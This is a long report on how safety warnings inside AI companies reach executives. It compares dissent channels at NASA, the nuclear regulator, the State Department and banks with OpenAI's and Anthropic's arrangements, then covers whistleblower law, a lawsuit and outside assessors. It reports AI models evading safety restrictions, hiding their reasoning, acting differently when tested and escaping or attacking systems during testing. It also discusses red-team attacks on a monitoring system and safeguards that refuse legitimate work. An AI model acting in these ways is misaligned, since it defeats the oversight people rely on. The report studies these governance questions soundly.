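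They worried that reinforcement learning can teach models to get around safety restrictions to earn rewards, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning. Models can also recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*. If so, more testing won't necessarily give executives a reliable answer.

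Some insiders think the companies can fix these problems, while others want them to stop training new models. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, companies could take a middle course by keeping the most capable models for internal use or offering limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

Keeping a model inside the company makes it harder for criminals to misuse but doesn't stop it from escaping or attacking other systems. The models that breached Hugging Face, for example, were in internal testing. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may hold back even when this is costly. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

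Some employees also believed that executives had become "out of touch" with the severity of the risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful*. The report doesn't establish how common that belief is, because its two dozen anonymous sources are a small fraction of the companies' staff and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist.

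### What delay costs

Delaying or restricting a model also hurts people who would use it responsibly. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, and might also affect long-running tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. For example, a hospital's security team might have to wait for permission to use a model that could find a flaw in its systems before a criminal does.

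Anthropic relaxed some of its safeguards in September after customers complained about refusals. It said its new models would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Executives who rely on complaints will hear more about excessive caution than about the benefits of safeguards, because customers notice unnecessary refusals immediately, while people whom a safeguard protects from an attack usually don't know it.

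Pauses also delay research, including safety research. OpenAI said that its new security requirements had caused great cost and delays, and it moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first.

Critics of a slowdown also worry about competitors. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This argument is stronger against a long national pause than against delaying one model for four weeks. Even if a competitor catches up, the company may have used the delay to give defenders a head start or repair its own security. A delay is much harder to justify if nobody uses it for either purpose.

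### What the public record leaves out

When an executive quietly accepts a warning, or overrules it and nothing goes wrong, outsiders see an ordinary launch either way. The publicly known cases can therefore badly misrepresent how often executives act on warnings from safety staff.

Suppose that executives overrule a share o of warnings. Let a be the chance that an overruled warning becomes public, and b the chance that an accepted one does. Among the public cases, the share in which executives overruled the warning will be

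(o × a) / (o × a + (1 − o) × b).

Publicly known cases can make a company that accepts more safety warnings look worse than one that accepts fewer. Suppose executives at one company overrule 20% of warnings. If 25% of those cases leak and only 5% of accepted warnings become known, executives will have overruled staff in 56% of the cases the public knows about. Suppose executives at a second company overrule 60% of warnings, hide nine out of ten of those cases, and publicise half of the warnings they accept. They will have overruled staff in only 23% of the cases the public knows about.

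Anthropic told Axios in November that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen security. In August it disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily and which performed noticeably better on many internal tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to release, which suggests that it was not withheld for safety.

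Today Headline reported that Anthropic faced a backlash after revealing that Opus 4, in a test, had alerted authorities to unethical use. Such reactions give other companies a reason to disclose less.

Even a complete list of decisions wouldn't show which ones were right. When executives delay a release because of a warning, they know what the company lost by waiting but may never learn whether the delay prevented any harm. If they overrule the warning and release the system, they may learn within days that the warning was correct, as OpenAI did with its flattering GPT-4o update.

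## Independent reviewers and dissent channels inside organisations

To make warnings less likely to be lost, some organisations appoint a reviewer who doesn't depend on the managers under review, or give every employee a procedure for sending disagreements to senior managers. Space agencies, nuclear regulators, diplomatic services and banks used both designs long before AI companies did, so there is some record of how these designs fail.

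### NASA's technical authority

After the Columbia accident, NASA took the power to waive technical standards away from the managers responsible for schedule and cost. It introduced one arrangement in 2005 and replaced it in 2006. Programme managers still run their projects, but separate technical authorities cover engineering, safety and crew health. A manager who wants to depart from a standard needs approval from the authority responsible for that standard. These authorities are funded independently of the project and report through their own chain to senior officials such as NASA's chief engineer.

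When a danger to people remains, NASA's rules require the technical authority to agree that the risk is acceptable, the manager to accept it, and the people who will bear it, or their representative, to consent. AI companies have rough equivalents of the first two agreements, but nobody in a launch meeting consents on behalf of outsiders whom the model could be used to harm, such as a hospital that a criminal might attack.

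NASA also now lets team members agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and file a formal dissent. If someone files a dissent, both sides write a joint document setting out the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and take it to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal as far as the head of the agency. If time is short, a manager may proceed before the dispute is resolved, but must tell the officials above them.

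The first serious test came in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia. Chief engineer Christopher Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor both recorded a "no-go" because foam might still come off part of the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Neither appealed, because they thought the danger was mainly to the shuttle. The crew could shelter on the space station if it was damaged. Discovery flew safely in July. Griffin knew who disagreed and why, which NASA's senior managers had not known before the Challenger launch.

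The later safety record can't show whether the reform worked. NASA lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights and none in the remaining 22, but if the risk had stayed at 2 in 113, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been about 68%. Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT simulated the first version of the reform in 2005. In some runs, the authority lost credibility, which made it less effective and reduced its credibility further.

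### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, can formally object both before and after a decision. An employee can refuse to concur with a draft, and the written objection goes with the draft to whoever signs it. Any employee can also file a "differing professional opinion" against an established position.

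An employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who disagrees with an agency decision normally has to try an informal discussion before filing a formal objection. In the objection, the employee explains what the agency's position is, why they think it is wrong and what could happen if it stands. A senior manager then appoints a small panel of people who did not work on the decision, including one from a list of names the employee suggests. The panel reports to the head of the office, who must send the employee a written decision with reasons. The employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official and can ask the NRC to publish the file. Filing an objection doesn't suspend the disputed decision.

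The procedure can be very slow. In the early 1990s Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, objected to the way the agency let plants keep using cracked steam generator tubes. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety did not report on the dispute until 2001, when it found merit in several of his objections. Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, got a quicker answer but lost. In 2013 he argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. A panel and an appeal official both disagreed. The NRC published the case in 2014, so outsiders could read both arguments.

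NRC staff have mixed opinions of the agency's dissent procedures. In a 2018 internal study of reprisals, some employees who had used the procedures believed that doing so had hurt their careers. People who file have already lost an argument, so they may judge the procedures too harshly, but colleagues who hear their stories will still hesitate to use them. In 2016, instead of using the procedures, seven NRC engineers petitioned the agency as private citizens over an electrical flaw that they thought affected nearly every US reactor.

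### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, after diplomats protested against the invasion of Cambodia. It lets an employee send a policy disagreement to the secretary of state's office without a supervisor's approval. The Policy Planning Staff, an internal think tank, distributes the message to senior officials and manages the reply. The department's manual allows two working days for an acknowledgement and normally 30 to 60 for a substantive answer, and it forbids reprisals.

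The US State Department's ban on retaliation against staff who use its Dissent Channel did not protect one of the first people to use it. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the US consul general in Dhaka, forwarded a protest by 20 American officials against their government's silence over mass killings by Pakistan's army. President Richard Nixon kept his policy, and Blood lost his post.

Later dissenters seldom changed a decision either. In 2016, 51 diplomats urged military strikes on the Syrian government, but President Obama did not order any. About 1,000 employees signed a 2017 message against President Trump's travel ban. Trump's press secretary, Sean Spicer, told them to "get with the program" or go. Both messages leaked, which is likely when many people sign. Leaks make it harder for a president to change course, as with McChrystal's assessment of Afghanistan.

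A July 2021 message may have had more influence. Twenty-three staff at the embassy in Kabul warned that Afghanistan's government could collapse soon after US troops left, and asked for a faster evacuation. Secretary of State Antony Blinken read the message and replied, but the department had already begun preparing some evacuation flights, so outsiders can't tell how much the warning added. When a congressional committee demanded the text in 2023, Blinken resisted for months, arguing that employees would write less candidly if they expected Congress to read their messages.

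The historian Hannah Gurman has argued that the channel was partly a way to contain dissent, by giving unhappy diplomats an alternative to leaking or resigning. Managers can also use a guaranteed reply to contain dissent, by ending the exchange without reconsidering the policy. Still, a diplomat who gets a reasoned answer knows that somebody senior received the message.

### Risk officers at American banks

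Banks offer better statistical evidence, because many of them have the same kind of reviewer and their losses are public. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied large US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was, using published filings. Its ingredients were:

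- whether the company had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether they were among the five best-paid executives
- their pay as a share of the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with banking experience
- how often that committee met

The index includes pay as a sign of a risk officer's standing. If the chief executive earns $4 million, a risk officer who earns $2 million probably has more say than one who earns $500,000.

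During the financial crisis, companies that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, higher profits and share returns, and lower "tail risk". Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk by the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year.

Cautious banks may be more likely to hire strong risk officers, so the officers may not be what makes those banks cautious. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli related each year's risk to the previous year's index, compared each company with itself over time to remove lasting differences in culture, and used a statistical method that allows for past losses leading a bank to tighten its controls. These steps rule out the simplest version of the objection, but not the possibility that a new chief executive arrived at a reckless bank, promoted the risk officer and cut risky lending in the same year.

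Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board did better in the financial crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. Benjamin Keys and colleagues (2009) found that loans defaulted less often when the lender's risk managers received a larger share of the top executives' combined pay.

But merely creating the post may do harm. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found that banks took on more of the riskier new derivatives after appointing a chief risk officer. One explanation is that other managers felt freer to take risks once someone else was responsible for monitoring those risks. This doesn't contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, who measured how much standing the officer had as well as whether the bank had such an officer.

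#### HBOS

HBOS, a large British bank that needed a rescue in 2008, shows how weak an internal reviewer's position can be. Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, told Parliament in 2009 that he had warned the board that the bank's sales culture was out of balance with its controls. The chief executive, James Crosby, removed Moore in 2004 and replaced him with a manager from the sales side who had no background in risk management.

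HBOS denied dismissing Moore for raising concerns, and an investigation it commissioned from the accountants KPMG supported the bank. Moore's warnings were mainly about retail selling, while most of the later losses came from corporate and overseas lending, so he did not predict the collapse in detail. But a parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the weakness of the risk function at HBOS was "a matter of design, not accident". A function with so little standing was unlikely to restrain the corporate lenders either.

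### Three lines of defence, for banks and AI companies

Banks usually organise these roles as "three lines of defence". The business units that take risks, such as lending teams, are the first line and must manage those risks. The second line, a risk and compliance function, sets limits and challenges the business units. Internal auditors are the third line. They check whether the other two are doing their jobs, and report to the board.

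In *Three Lines of Defense against Risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that AI companies organise their risk management into three lines of defense. Researchers and product developers would form the first line, and a risk team, perhaps with legal and compliance staff, would form the second. An internal audit team would form the third and give the board information that doesn't pass through the executives. Schuett argues that defining these roles would reveal risks that nobody is responsible for and make it easier for directors to oversee management. Under this scheme, an auditor at OpenAI might have asked whether anyone was monitoring models during tests.

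HBOS had three lines of defence too. The same parliamentary commission wrote that the model had "promoted a wholly misplaced sense of security" across British banking, because it blurred responsibility and the reviewers lacked the status to challenge the people earning the money. The second and third lines may also repeat the mistakes of the first. If each line independently catches 80% of problems, 0.2³, or 0.8%, get past all three. But if the later reviewers rely on tests that the first line designed, they may miss the same problems, and up to 20% could get through.

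That second problem is worse in AI. A safety researcher may build a safeguard and then judge whether it is good enough, which puts the same person in both the first and second lines of defence. Few auditors could tell whether a test for deception works, and the people who could are mostly busy running such tests. Schuett's proposal would still clarify who should be asking these questions, but it can't supply people who understand the answers.

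### OpenAI's Raising Concerns policy

OpenAI opened an anonymous reporting line in April 2024, according to its background page on the *Raising Concerns Policy*, and published the policy that October. The current version, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), took effect in January. The company's Compliance team runs the line and can exchange messages with the person reporting without learning who they are.

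OpenAI has a separate process for reports of misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, which it investigates formally. The company aims to acknowledge these reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It may also check for retaliation about a month after closing certain types of case.

Under OpenAI's policy, an "AI safety concern", such as a gap in testing or a weak safeguard, gets a review rather than a formal investigation. Compliance and specialists in the subject check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may conclude that the right people have already dealt with the concern, or pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance then tells the employee that the review has finished. OpenAI sets no deadline and doesn't promise to explain the outcome, whereas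 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must give its employees a decision with reasons.

The lighter treatment can be defended because most safety concerns are disagreements about judgement, and having an investigator interview colleagues would be excessive when two researchers have read a test differently. Compliance's question is also sensible, since it would catch a warning that never reached the decision-makers. It would do less for the two employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring. The right people had seen that warning and rejected it, so a reviewer could have closed the case without anybody examining whether rejecting it was a mistake.

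The boundary between safety concerns and misconduct is also unclear. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern but an intentional violation of a safety policy as misconduct. An employee who sees colleagues skip a required test may not know whether they did so intentionally, which determines whether the company investigates. The list of misconduct also includes unauthorised use of alternative communication channels. That rule has an ordinary security purpose, but it means employees have to be careful where they privately discuss a worry before reporting it.

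The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI company staff, sent OpenAI a critique of the earlier, three-page policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new 13-page version at least partly met eight of its 13 recommendations, and called the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. But AIWI found no appeal process, no direct route to the board committee for a dissatisfied employee, and no regular reporting on how the system performs. It also could not tell how independent Compliance is of the legal department and executives.

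In September 2026 OpenAI added a separate procedure for models that behave in unintended ways and published six cases with it, according to *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag an incident. Gulf News reports in *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* that the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12, with no fixed time for complex ones. These targets apply when a specialist reports what a model did, but not when they report that an executive is about to release it too early.

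### Anthropic's noncompliance reports

Anthropic said in a November 2025 survey that its whistleblowing policy was not public, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). It published part of the policy a month later. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), or to Anthropic's president if they concerned the RSO.

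The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is stricter about who receives staff complaints. Staff can report anonymously or by name, and can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, a board member must be among the recipients. Anthropic commits to investigate promptly, document its findings and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate, so an executive can't keep a complaint from the board by finding it baseless. Anthropic does not commit in the policy to answering the person who made the report.

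These reports cover only possible breaches of the scaling policy. An employee who thinks a release follows the policy but is still too dangerous has no breach to report. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, so a dangerous release would now break fewer rules. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists a general forum for safety suggestions and an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products.

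The better route for that employee is probably the Risk Report. Anthropic asks staff to criticise each draft, and their criticism accompanies it to the executives and then the board. At least 200 employees see the final report unredacted. This process is close to the NRC's rule that an objection accompanies the draft, and it happens before the decision, when changing course is easier. However, it depends on someone compiling the criticism faithfully, and a summary could leave out the strongest objection.

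### How the designs compare

The table compares the designs. Its bank row describes the stronger arrangements in the studies, and many banks have weaker ones.

| Design | Who appoints the reviewer | Reviewer's pay | Reporting line | Reply owed to a dissenter | Power to stop a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA technical authority | Technical chain, outside the project | Funded outside the project | Up to the agency's head | Decision on a documented dissent | Can refuse waivers; agency's head can overrule |
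| NRC differing opinion | Senior manager; employee suggests one panellist | Ordinary salary | Head of office, then appeal | Written decision with reasons | None |
| Dissent Channel | Policy Planning Staff handles it | Ordinary salary | Secretary of state's office | Substantive reply | None |
| Bank chief risk officer | Varies | Among the top five | Board | None as standard | Varies |
| OpenAI safety concern | Compliance handles it | Not public | Leadership, SAG or board committee, at Compliance's discretion | Notice that the review has ended | None |
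| Anthropic noncompliance report | RSO or another executive receives it | Not public | Quarterly updates to the board | None promised | None from the report itself, but the RSO must approve releases |

High standing and direct access to the board have the strongest evidence, which comes from banks that went through the same crisis with different arrangements. The evidence is correlational, and bank losses appear in the accounts within a few years, whereas the risk of an AI catastrophe does not. It still suggests that an AI company should worry if its head of safety earns far less than its head of product and meets the directors only with the chief executive present. Unlike NASA's technical authorities, the SAG's members are appointed by the executive they advise.

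The evidence for a separate budget and control over waivers is weaker. These measures address a failure that investigators documented in detail, and the 2006 launch shows that they can help a disagreement reach the top of the agency intact, but this evidence comes only from NASA, which has few launches. The effect of having the power to stop a decision is even harder to judge, because three of the dissent procedures in the table have never included it and the bank studies did not separate its effect from those of pay and rank.

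Research on whistleblowing offers some evidence for anonymous reporting. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, and concluded that programmes work better with anonymous reporting, legal protection and financial rewards. The cases include only people who spoke up, so they can't show how many others anonymity would have persuaded. Anonymity also protects safety staff less than it seems to. If only four people understand how a model evades its monitors, anyone who reads an anonymous report about it can tell that one of those four probably wrote it.

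AIWI warns that speaking up internally can be dangerous, because 95% of the retaliation cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission documented involved people who had first reported inside their company. But this figure is weak evidence of how often people who report internally face retaliation. About 75% of successful whistleblowers at the commission had also gone to their employer first, and a company can hardly retaliate against someone it doesn't know has complained.

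Guaranteeing employees a written reply to their concerns could plausibly help, but it is almost untested. It should reduce the sense of futility that keeps employees quiet, and having to write down reasons may expose bad ones. However, diplomats have had this right for half a century and have seldom changed a policy. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing what AIWI asks for: how many reports they receive, how many of those are anonymous and how often reporters suffer retaliation. A low count on its own could mean that staff have few worries or that they have little trust in the channel. A high share of anonymous reports would point to low trust.

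## Routes past the chief executive: boards, regulators, outside assessors and the public

Safety staff who have lost the argument inside the company can still turn to people the chief executive doesn't control. They can go to the directors, report the company to a regulator, talk to an outside assessor, or resign and explain why in public. Most of these routes are slow, and few can prevent a release.

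### Boards

#### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company voted to remove him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman.

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but hardly anyone they depended on supported them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

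Employees had money at stake because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors had also told them very little about why they fired Altman. The employees' threat to leave showed that the board couldn't run the company without them, but it didn't show that the directors were wrong about Altman.

It isn't clear how far the dispute was about safety. A law firm that investigated the dismissal concluded in 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and had not acted over product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that some directors also felt they knew too little about Altman's other investments to tell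 how he might profit from OpenAI's deals. The law firm's conclusion and Toner's statement could both be right, because directors who can't trust what they hear about safety can't oversee it, even if they have no objection to a particular model.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority over Altman, but the staff and Microsoft had real authority. Directors who remember that week will probably hesitate to dismiss a chief executive over a safety warning. Delaying a model would be much easier for them, because nobody has to choose between the board and the company's leader.

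#### Committees with narrower powers

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can order a release to be delayed. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally requested two delays and had often held up a model by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. If that is typical, the committee may affect more releases by asking for data than by using its power to halt them.

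The committee has to know what to ask, though. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the committee's part-time members had their own staff. It also couldn't establish whether OpenAI had told them about earlier failures of its test environments before the Hugging Face attack. Every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the board of the company it oversees. OpenAI had agreed to have a second nonprofit-only director within a year of its October 2025 restructuring, but had not named one by September. Directors in this position depend heavily on executives for information about those executives' decisions, so a specialist who can reach the directors directly may be unusually valuable.

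Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust acts mainly by choosing directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the company's founding arrangements let them elect a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. They chose the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Choosing directors affects who hears a warning, but it is a slow way to influence a release due next week. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

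### Whistleblower law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It was the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Its whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They cover most safety staff but not contractors, and they may not cover an engineer on another team who notices a problem.

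Covered employees can report a breach of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Employees must have reasonable cause for their belief, but they don't have to prove it.

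They can take the report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The act doesn't protect them if they go to a journalist or an outside assessor instead.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must update the person who reported every month and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except that an officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. Under its policy on safety concerns, OpenAI promises only a notice when the review ends, so an employee whose concern meets the legal test is entitled to more than the policy offers. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action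 anyway.

These rules would not have helped the testers who thought the flattering GPT-4o update felt "slightly off", because they had neither a specific danger of mass death nor a breach of the law to report.

Because large developers must publish a safety framework and then follow it, the rule about breaches lets an employee report a departure from the framework as a violation of the law. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February of violating the act in its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI denied it.

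Companies can reduce this risk by promising less. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI did so in May, when it adopted its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the act. The coalition says the new framework omits some commitments in the older Preparedness Framework, such as stopping development at the Critical level and making the SAG responsible for judging thresholds. If the coalition is right, an employee who saw executives bypass the SAG might have evidence that they broke a company rule but not the law.

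#### Europe and Congress

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act. The directive protects more people than California's law, including contractors, former employees and job applicants. Anyone it protects can report directly to the authorities, and sometimes to the public, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But the report must concern a breach, and a researcher employed in San Francisco might struggle to use European law against an American employer.

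US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and it went to committee. As introduced, the bill would protect employees and contractors nationwide. It would also let them report a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. That would cover many disputes in which an executive understands a warning and rejects it.

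#### What happens to employees who expose fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) covers 216 cases of alleged fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said their employer had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their duties.

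That figure leaves out people who stayed anonymous and people whose managers quietly fixed the problem, so it doesn't measure how dangerous it is to raise a concern in general. It is more relevant to a specialist considering a public accusation, although the law has changed since those cases.

Financial rewards seemed to make employees more likely to expose fraud. In health care, where a whistleblower can often collect 15–30% of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. California's AI law offers no such reward. Safety staff also have a harder case to make than an accountant with a false invoice, because the disaster they predict may never happen even if they were right about the risk.

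### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

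The state bases its case on a law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, a legal claim about conduct that harms or endangers a community. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it works and give up profits from the disputed practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Bonta also wants fines of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The complaint names two OpenAI entities and cites more than 80 occasions on which the company reported losing control of agents during tests. If a court counted 80 violations by each entity, the fines would total 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, which is trivial for a company seeking a valuation of over $1 trillion. A court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the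 fines. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the 80 incidents are OpenAI's own reports, not confirmed attacks on other organisations.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said the company has worked extensively and openly to address the problem since the attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

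The suit could still change how executives treat written warnings. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble, and an email in which an employee warned of the danger is good evidence that it was foreseeable. Executives who know this have a reason to respond properly to such warnings, but also to discourage staff from putting them in writing.

Bonta has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, and says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the incidents. SB 53 may protect safety staff who respond, if their information meets the law's criteria. But the state sued four months after the attack, and a lawsuit is more likely to affect the next decision than to reverse the one a specialist objected to.

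### Outside assessors

An assessor who works inside the company can look at evidence while there is still time to act on it. In September 2026 Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has. On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. They came with much narrower terms:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Main limit |
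|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could secretly work against their developers without detection | Six people for four months, with access to selected models, data and staff |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Check the quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
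| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

ITPro reports that OpenAI also said the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Leading AI companies made those commitments this autumn at President Trump's urging, and promised to police themselves.

Apollo's publication terms protect unfavourable findings fairly well. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Suppose a specialist tells Apollo that executives dismissed a warning in a meeting. If no document records the meeting,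 OpenAI could decline to confirm the account, and Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited the report.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors are there for only a short time and have no access to the company's Slack messages, and none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce may come closer to doing that in early 2027, when a planned second assessment would include information on how test results affect release decisions. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October make similar criticisms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues "Why are we having these conversations at all?" during the negotiations over access.

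Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the assessors' team members and chooses which staff they can talk to. (Mother Jones' publisher is suing OpenAI.) Control over interviews is a serious weakness, because the employee most worth talking to may be the one whose advice the executives rejected. Some limits on access are reasonable, since a company has legitimate secrets to protect and an assessor who could download everything would be a security risk.

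#### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic has gone further, giving six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architectures. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

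Other assessors get less access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access, and assessors on the lowest need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has this lowest level of access while it reviews the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what assessors could publish. Both companies still choose their own assessors.

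Limited access can produce useful results. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI redacted some of what METR could share, but an executive can't easily dismiss a demonstrated vulnerability as one cautious employee's opinion. But assessors can't order a company to fix a vulnerability or delay a release because of it.

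### Resigning in public

Safety specialists can resign without anyone's permission, but each can do it only once. After Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, the company dissolved the team he had led with Sutskever and moved its work into other research groups. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Altman reaffirmed that summer a promise to devote at least 20% of the company's computing power to safety, which Leike had accused OpenAI of breaking. Leike's departure seems to have helped get the promise repeated publicly, but the people who wanted OpenAI to keep it had lost their most senior advocates.

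Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first".

Two senior people who stayed at Anthropic then backed parts of Coxon's warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Hubinger added in a post that the risk from present models was low (quoted in Financial Express, 2026,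 *‘I resigned from Anthropic’*). This suggests that one resignation can make it easier for colleagues to speak without leaving, at least at a company that tolerates their speaking out.

#### Robinson's argument from nuclear safety

David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, resigned soon afterwards and explained why in *The Atlantic*. Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", fixing problems after they appear. That works if the company can recover from each mistake, but not if one of them is an irreversible loss of control.

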